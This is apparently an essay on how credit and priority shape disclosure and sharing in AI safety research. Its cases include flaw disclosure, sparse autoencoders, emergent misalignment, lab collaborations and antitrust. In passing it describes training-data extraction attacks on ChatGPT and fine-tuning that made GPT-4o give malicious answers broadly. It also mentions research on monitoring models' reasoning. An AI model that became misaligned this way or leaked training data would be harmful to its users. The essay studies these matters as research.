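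Researchers have used the same procedure for AI. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that ChatGPT could reveal text it had been trained on. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. The delay gave OpenAI time to respond, and the researchers still got credit for the finding.

Many AI flaws fit the procedure less well. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities, which have a specific and feasible repair, from behavioural flaws, such as patterns that make a model unreliable or harm its users' wellbeing. Most of the problems Transluce studies are behavioural. A lab may need to retrain a model to change its behaviour, and people may disagree about whether the behaviour is a flaw. A finder who agreed to wait for a repair might therefore wait indefinitely.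 For this reason, Transluce follows traditional security practice more closely for vulnerabilities, and aims to warn developers in advance where this is likely to reduce harm.

Credit is harder to secure for these flaws too. OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers only to flaws in software it distributes, not to problems on its own servers. People use most of its models through those servers, so someone who discovers that a model gives dangerous advice would probably not get a number. OpenAI's bug bounty programme pays people who report security flaws. The money may be a fair substitute for credit if the finder is a professional, but it is less useful to an academic who needs publications.

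When OpenAI itself finds flaws in other organisations' software, it doesn't commit to a fixed publication date. Its policy on such reports allows it to publish if, for example, the vendor agrees or there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw. This avoids exposing users before a complicated repair is ready, but gives the vendor less reason to hurry. A large company can wait because its reputation doesn't depend on being first with any one flaw.

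### Legal protection for outsiders

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading AI companies' terms of use, and the way companies enforced them, discouraged independent researchers from doing honest safety testing. The terms are meant to stop misuse, but a researcher checking whether a model will produce something harmful can look much like someone who wants to misuse it. Some researchers feared that testing a model or publishing the results could lead to a lawsuit or the loss of their account.

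Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise good-faith researchers a legal safe harbour, which would protect them from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. The technical one may matter more from day to day, because a company can suspend an account in minutes, and a researcher who loses access halfway through a project may no longer be the first to publish. Some companies gave selected researchers special access, but Longpre and colleagues considered these programmes a poor substitute, partly because they weren't independent of the companies' interests.

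Longpre and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that the channels for reporting AI flaws lagged far behind those in software security. They recommended a standard report form, company disclosure programmes that covered more than security and protected researchers legally, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system would be especially useful because different companies' models can have the same flaw. A finder who tells only one lab leaves the others' users exposed, and one who has to contact ten labs separately may publish the flaw instead.

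Since then, evaluators have begun to agree on common standards. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and requires evaluators to publish a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its working conditions at OpenAI. A standard makes it easier for a small evaluator to refuse bad terms without seeming difficult, because the evaluator can point to the terms that others accept.

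The embedded programmes give evaluators much better access than they had in 2024, but the labs choose which organisations take part. A graduate student who finds that a popular model deceives its users can't negotiate a redaction clause or appeal to a board committee. She can publish immediately and get the credit, or warn the company and hope that it acknowledges her, fixes the problem and leaves her account open. A guaranteed acknowledgment and a fixed deadline would make warning the company less risky for her, even when it can't fully fix the flaw.

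## Cases of parallel discovery and of joint work between rivals

Anyone with some computing power can try many safety techniques on a small model without a contract with a lab, so outsiders and frontier labs sometimes pursue the same idea at the same time. In two cases, dated posts and papers let readers work out who published each step and whether the group that shared first lost credit by doing so.

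### Reading a model's internal features

Researchers trying to understand what a language model computes would like each of its artificial neurons to stand for one thing, but many neurons respond to several. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

In a 2022 paper, *Toy Models of Superposition*, Anthropic researchers suggested that a model may hold more concepts, or *features*, than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. They proposed three ways of dealing with this, including *dictionary learning*, a family of methods for working out the combinations. Anthropic thus told other teams what the problem was and where they might find a solution before it had one itself.

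Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who worked at a start-up called Conjecture, took up dictionary learning. They posted their first results on a forum in December 2022, in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes in a snapshot of a model's internal activity, rewrites it as a list of feature strengths, and tries to rebuild the snapshot from the list. Training makes this total as small as possible:

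error in the rebuilt snapshot + α × sum of the feature strengths.

The second term penalizes using many features at once, and α sets the size of the penalty. Sharkey and his colleagues didn't know whether the autoencoder would learn the real features or just a convenient way to compress the data, so they made artificial data from features they had chosen. With a suitable α, the autoencoder recovered those features almost completely. Its results on a small language model looked different enough to need more experiments.

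They posted the report without waiting for those experiments because they wanted others to start extracting features as early as possible. They warned readers that the results were preliminary and incomplete. In April 2023 Sharkey added slides in *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* and explained that the team had had little time for the project since the first post.

In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to larger language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Using an automated score, they found the features easier to interpret, on average, than neurons or the output of older methods. Sharkey, by then at Apollo Research, was one of the five authors, and another listed no institution. Anthropic's paper, which had 24 authors, followed less than five weeks later and examined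 a smaller model in much more detail.

| Date | Researchers | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Anthropic | Explain the problem and suggest dictionary learning |
| December 2022 | Sharkey, Braun and Millidge | Recover known features from artificial data |
| April 2023 | Sharkey | Posts early results from a very small language model |
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | Find interpretable features in models with 70 million and 410 million parameters |
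| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | Extract thousands of features from a one-layer model and study them closely |

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge posted their interim report early, and both later teams credited them. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that they were building on the report. Bricken and colleagues wrote that Sharkey's team "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning", and especially for the sparse autoencoder, which Anthropic had been exploring as one of several approaches. They also described Cunningham's work as a parallel investigation and thanked four of its five authors for comments.

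Sharkey's team would probably have received less credit if they had waited, because they had little time to continue and other researchers were already working on the problem. Even with a generous acknowledgment of the original post, many later researchers may cite only the longer, more polished papers.

Their post also created a public record of who knew what. Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's paper, had commented on the interim report before it appeared. His colleagues say he was the first at Anthropic to build sparse autoencoders for this purpose and to argue for them. The documents don't show whether he had the idea before he read the draft. If Sharkey had only described the result to him in conversation, outsiders could not have known that Conjecture had found it early.

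Conjecture did keep its code private. In *[Replication] Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models*, outside researchers repeated the experiment on artificial data and released their own code so that others could extend it. Their post mentions the April update, so they published it at least four months after the interim report. Sharkey answered their questions, which suggests that the code stayed private because the company owned it, not because he wanted to keep a lead.

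Anthropic also took a risk by publishing its 2022 paper, which gave outsiders the problem they went on to work on. Cunningham's group then published first. Anthropic probably lost little, judging by the protein races, where losing by such a narrow margin didn't reduce citations.

### A discovery that OpenAI followed up

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, including Owain Evans, founder of the Berkeley research group Truthful AI, reported that training a model to behave badly in one narrow task could make it behave badly in general. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called *emergent misalignment*. They had adapted the training data from a 2024 study led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, so their discovery also depended on Anthropic's earlier openness.

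Soon afterwards, two members of the team posted *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a list of follow-up projects in six categories. They planned to try some themselves but didn't yet know which. They decided not to track who was working on what, because they thought the problems were open-ended enough that separate groups would rarely duplicate each other's work. A researcher who cared only about credit would be unlikely to give rivals a list of promising next steps unless she had more ideas than time to pursue them.

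Readers used the comments under the post to share the kind of negative results that seldom become papers. One reader tried the same training on a Google model and saw no misalignment. Someone replied that five attempts per question might be too few. Other readers had trouble reproducing the effect in Meta's Llama models, and a later commenter explained that Llama did show it with different training data. People may have bothered to share their failures because a comment takes only a few minutes to write.

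OpenAI published its follow-up on 18 June 2025, about four months after the original discovery. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and also found it after training models on bad advice in eight other areas, from health to car maintenance. They also produced it by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives only a score for each answer.

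OpenAI's researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to find out why it happened. Among about 2.1 million features inside GPT-4o, they identified ten that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. The most important was active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. A technique that outsiders and Anthropic had developed in public thus helped OpenAI explain a flaw that outsiders had found in its own model.

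Betley's team kept the credit for the discovery. Wang and colleagues named them in the second sentence of their abstract, used their term for the effect and tested models with 44 of their questions. They announced the work in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), where they credited Betley's study with inspiring several other groups and recommended one group's open models to readers.

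The models of intermediate results predict that Betley's team would publish at once. The discovery was surprising enough to earn plenty of credit by itself. The team also had little chance of being first to explain what happened inside GPT-4o, because OpenAI let customers train the model but not inspect its internal activity.

Other groups worked on the follow-up questions at the same time as OpenAI. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* presented small models that gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time and coherent ones 99 per cent of the time, compared with 6 and 69 per cent for earlier versions. The team released all its code, data and models. This makes it easier for others to compete, but it also makes the team's models the obvious choice for anyone studying the effect, and people who use them can be expected to cite the paper.

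Both cases ended well for the people who shared early, but they aren't a random sample. We can reconstruct them because the later teams said where their ideas came from. If a lab used an outsider's post without mentioning it, the case would be much harder to find.

### What a dated post can prove

A forum post shows that its author had an idea by a certain date, but not that a later team learned the idea from the post.

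In a comment on the list of open problems, one reader proposed that training a model to "do bad things" in general was simpler than training it only to write insecure code. To test this, he planned to train a very small add-on to a model, shrink it as far as possible, and see whether broad misalignment still appeared. *Model Organisms* later reported that a rank-1 add-on, the smallest possible kind, was enough. The comment is good evidence that the reader thought of the test, but the researchers may never have seen it. Most scientists would give the credit to the people who ran the experiment.

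A post also protects its author's claim to credit only if other researchers look for it. Conference reviewers may not know the forums, and nobody has a clear duty to search through comments. Even researchers who cite a post can misdate it. Cunningham and colleagues cite the interim report as a 2023 work, although Sharkey, one of the coauthors, had posted it in December 2022. Getting the year wrong could matter more if two groups published closer together. Authors can reduce the problem by also putting a short, citable paper online, though this takes some of the time that posting was meant to save.

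### Keeping quiet because of danger

By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit and one of the oldest groups in the field, announced in November 2018 that it would keep most new results private unless it decided to release them. It feared that some of its ideas could help others build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. It also expected its researchers to think more freely if they didn't have to consider whether each idea was safe to publish.

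The desire for credit doesn't explain MIRI's policy of withholding finished results as well as early steps. Its researchers gave up public recognition that might have helped them find other jobs, and MIRI had no product to protect.

In late 2020 MIRI reported that the research programme behind its nondisclosure policy had made much less progress than it had hoped, and began looking for other approaches. In 2024 it shifted its focus mainly to public policy and communication. If MIRI had kept the work secret to protect a lead, we would expect it to have published the work after abandoning it, but it has released little. This is consistent with a concern about misuse, although failed research also earns little credit and takes time to write up. Whatever the reason, other groups can't tell which approaches MIRI has already tried.

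A policy on dangerous findings need not stop a group from sharing safe ones. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, cites an internal Conjecture policy for handling hazardous information. Conjecture adopted it in 2022, the same year its researchers rushed out their interim report on sparse autoencoders. MIRI's researchers had to justify publishing. If a group instead presumes openness and requires a reason for secrecy, a harmless result is less likely to go unpublished because a busy researcher did nothing.

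### Two credit disputes in mathematics

Two recent disputes outside safety research arose when a frontier lab and outside researchers worked on the same problem. In November 2026 a committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. But the committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof depended on.

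The committee could compare the proof with the earlier researchers' work because they had published it. A dispute two months before was harder to settle because it concerned unpublished work. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that the company said it had started its effort on 1 September.

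The mathematicians Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on a related problem. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress the week before and then adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied that their work had influenced the proof. He said the model had solved a simpler problem, about the Euler equations, by completely different means. But he also said it had developed the full proof over the weekend, which by Buckmaster's account was after OpenAI had heard the news. The full proof used a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

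OpenAI later credited both men with concurrent work on the simpler problem and offered to recognise their priority in a joint announcement. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* argued that a company doesn't usually make such an offer if it considers the allegation baseless. The offer may also have been a courtesy or an easy way to end an argument, so it doesn't establish whether OpenAI used the pair's ideas.

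The speed of OpenAI's work is a problem for anyone with an unfinished result. Suppose Ana has completed the first of two equally hard steps, each worth one unit of credit, and a lab can work nine times as fast as she can. If the lab is already working on step 1, she can expect 1.1 units from publishing and only 0.29 from hiding. But publishing may bring the lab into the race. If the lab would otherwise stay away, she could hide step 1, finish step 2 alone and earn 2 units. She should publish only if she thinks there is more than about a 53 per cent chance that the lab is already at work.

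As AI speeds up research, outsiders may therefore become more secretive about ideas that labs haven't noticed, and quicker to publish ideas that labs are already pursuing. Axios also asked whether researchers can safely use a lab's AI tools on unpublished discoveries. Safety researchers use those tools too, and even if no lab looks at their work, some may hold back ideas because they can't be sure of that.

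### Rivals who publish together

In July 2025 about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper on the value of being able to read a model's reasoning. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, were lead authors. According to Korbak and colleagues, they started the project before they joined OpenAI. As outsiders, they may have found it easier to bring rival companies together, because no company had to join a project led by a competitor.

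This was a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting a discovery, so its authors had no finding to race each other to publish. A company could let its staff sign it without revealing how it trained its models. Each author also gave up little by sharing credit with so many others, since nobody was claiming to have found something first.

Balesni later tried to turn the paper's advice into commitments, which was harder. A company that promised to keep its models' reasoning readable might have to give up a better product, and extra scientific credit is unlikely to make up for that. Balesni and his colleagues wrote that a leaked news story about OpenAI's designs had undermined this effort. Companies that fear leaks may share less with the people trying to negotiate an agreement.

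In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published a different kind of joint work, in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They agreed to release their findings at the same time, so neither could embarrass the other by publishing first. Each company signed its own report, so they had little reason to argue over credit.

An exchange in which two rival labs test each other's models gets around a lab's reluctance to announce its own models' flaws, because a competitor looks for them instead. Each lab may accept criticism in return for the right to criticize the other. The arrangement could break down if one lab's models were much worse, because that lab would expect to lose more from the comparison.

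Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the two companies tested only models they had already released. He suggests they may have feared that sharing unreleased ones would draw attention from regulators. They also had ordinary commercial reasons to keep new models from a competitor. The exercise therefore left out the models that outsiders are least able to test.

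### Private sharing and antitrust law

Companies can also share safety findings without publishing them. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement among its members to share information about flaws that could make a model unsafe, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and potentially dangerous capabilities. Felstead lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

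The arrangement resembles the contract to share that Strevens described, but it is voluntary. Felstead notes that the companies have disclosed very little about how it works. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies exchange findings every week or hardly ever, or whether one contributes much less than the rest.

An engineer who reports a flaw through the Forum gets no public credit. That is a weakness if credit motivates her, but it also removes a reason to wait until the finding is impressive enough for a paper. The Forum could give her some credit by naming her once members have fixed the flaw, as software vendors do. Doing so would also help developers outside the Forum, who learn nothing from these exchanges unless a member publishes the finding separately.

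Antitrust law could hinder such cooperation. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. An exchange of safety tests would probably fall under the rule of reason. An agreement to pause development of a dangerous model is legally riskier, because a court might see it as competitors agreeing to restrict output.

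In December 2024, American regulators withdrew their guidelines on which collaborations between competitors were unlikely to cause legal trouble. This added to the legal uncertainty that Felstead thinks discourages labs from working together.

The law hasn't deterred all companies from working together. The Forum announced its agreement about three months after the regulators withdrew the guidelines, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models later that year. The law may be a more serious obstacle to agreements about pausing or about unreleased models. A company that prefers secrecy for commercial reasons can also use the law as an excuse.

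Felstead says a company can show that it is sincere by asking the Justice Department to review a specific plan and say how it would apply the law. He calls this onerous and would prefer new guidelines or legislation. Congress has already protected companies that share information about cybersecurity threats, and it could do the same for AI safety findings. Another law limits the damages companies may have to pay over joint research ventures, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Changes like these would reduce the legal risk of sharing but wouldn't increase the credit for it, so they would help most where a lab already wants to share.

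### Deposits, disclosure rules and paid replication

Other proposals would change how researchers earn credit. In 2023, Wasil and colleagues recommended a system for findings that could be dangerous to publish. Researchers would write a paper, record its date and store it in a private, encrypted archive with a note explaining why they had held it back. They would release it when another team published a similar finding. If nobody did so within a set time, they could choose to publish it. Galileo and Robert Hooke similarly used anagrams to record discoveries before revealing them.

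This deposit system weakens the incentive to publish early. When each step earns one unit of credit, Ana expects 1.5 units from publishing step 1 and 1.25 from hiding it. Suppose she can instead deposit step 1 and release her paper when Ben publishes his. If the two papers split the credit equally, she expects 1.5 units from hiding step 1, so she no longer has a reason to publish early. If readers give her all the credit because her deposit came first, she expects 1.75.

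Wasil and colleagues expected citations and media coverage to be split, which they saw as a disadvantage. For harmless safety techniques, the split is useful because it leaves researchers some reason to publish first. Wasil and colleagues also recognised that the system could delay safety research, and proposed letting researchers apply for an exemption.

The system suits dangerous findings that several teams could make. It works badly for a flaw in a lab's unreleased model, since no other team can find the flaw and trigger the release. The lab could leave an embarrassing result in the archive indefinitely and still say it had followed the rules. A fixed release date, like the one-year limit in structural biology, would prevent this if extensions were allowed only for findings that were still dangerous.

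Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose rules for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Authors who say that a powerful model is safe enough to release would have to list each such claim and the evidence needed to check it. They would normally publish that evidence, but could show it to a confidential panel if publication would be dangerous. If they could do neither, they could still describe the result but not use it to argue that the model was safe.

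These rules make sharing more rewarding by reducing the credit for papers that share too little. In the earlier example, Ana did best by publishing a vague account of step 1. Let *v* be the fraction of the usual credit that a vague paper earns. She expects *v* + 0.75 units of credit from the vague paper and 1.5 from a complete one. The complete paper is better for her if *v* is below 0.75, so reviewers could change her choice without rejecting every vague paper.

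The rules would also make publishing more work, and academics couldn't easily avoid it because they need conference papers for their careers. A frontier lab can put its findings on its own website, as Anthropic did with its sparse autoencoder paper, and still get plenty of attention. If the rules are too burdensome, labs may submit fewer safety papers, and outside reviewers would see less of their evidence. Regulators and customers could prevent this by giving less weight to safety claims that hadn't met the conference's standard, wherever the lab published them.

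Vishwarupe and colleagues want the strictest evidence for the claims with the largest consequences, but even good evidence needs checking. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. With so small a sample, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could be as high as about 28 per cent.

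The measure probably misses some replications, because a paper can't usually cite one that comes out after it. Researchers repeated both of the discoveries above. Anthropic published a replication with its sparse autoencoder paper. It had invited outside researchers to comment in advance, and one of them, Neel Nanda, trained his own autoencoder on a different model and released it with a tutorial. But both discoveries attracted unusual attention, and Nanda could expect many readers, unlike someone who checks a little-known safety test.

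Navaie includes independent verification in a proposed code of eight principles that funders, conferences and labs could apply. Funders could go further and pay for replications directly, which would lower the cost of checking a result without changing the priority rule to reward whoever comes second. A salary for replication would give safety researchers an income that doesn't depend on being first, as a teaching salary does for academics.

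Paid replication could also encourage the original researchers to share. A confirmed result should earn more credit than an unchecked one, and to get that confirmation, a team has to give the funder's replicators its code and explain the details. Researchers with weak results would have less reason to cooperate, so the funder should choose which papers to check and publicly name any team that refuses to help. It should also pay replicators the same whether the replication succeeds or fails, and require a test strong enough to detect the original effect.
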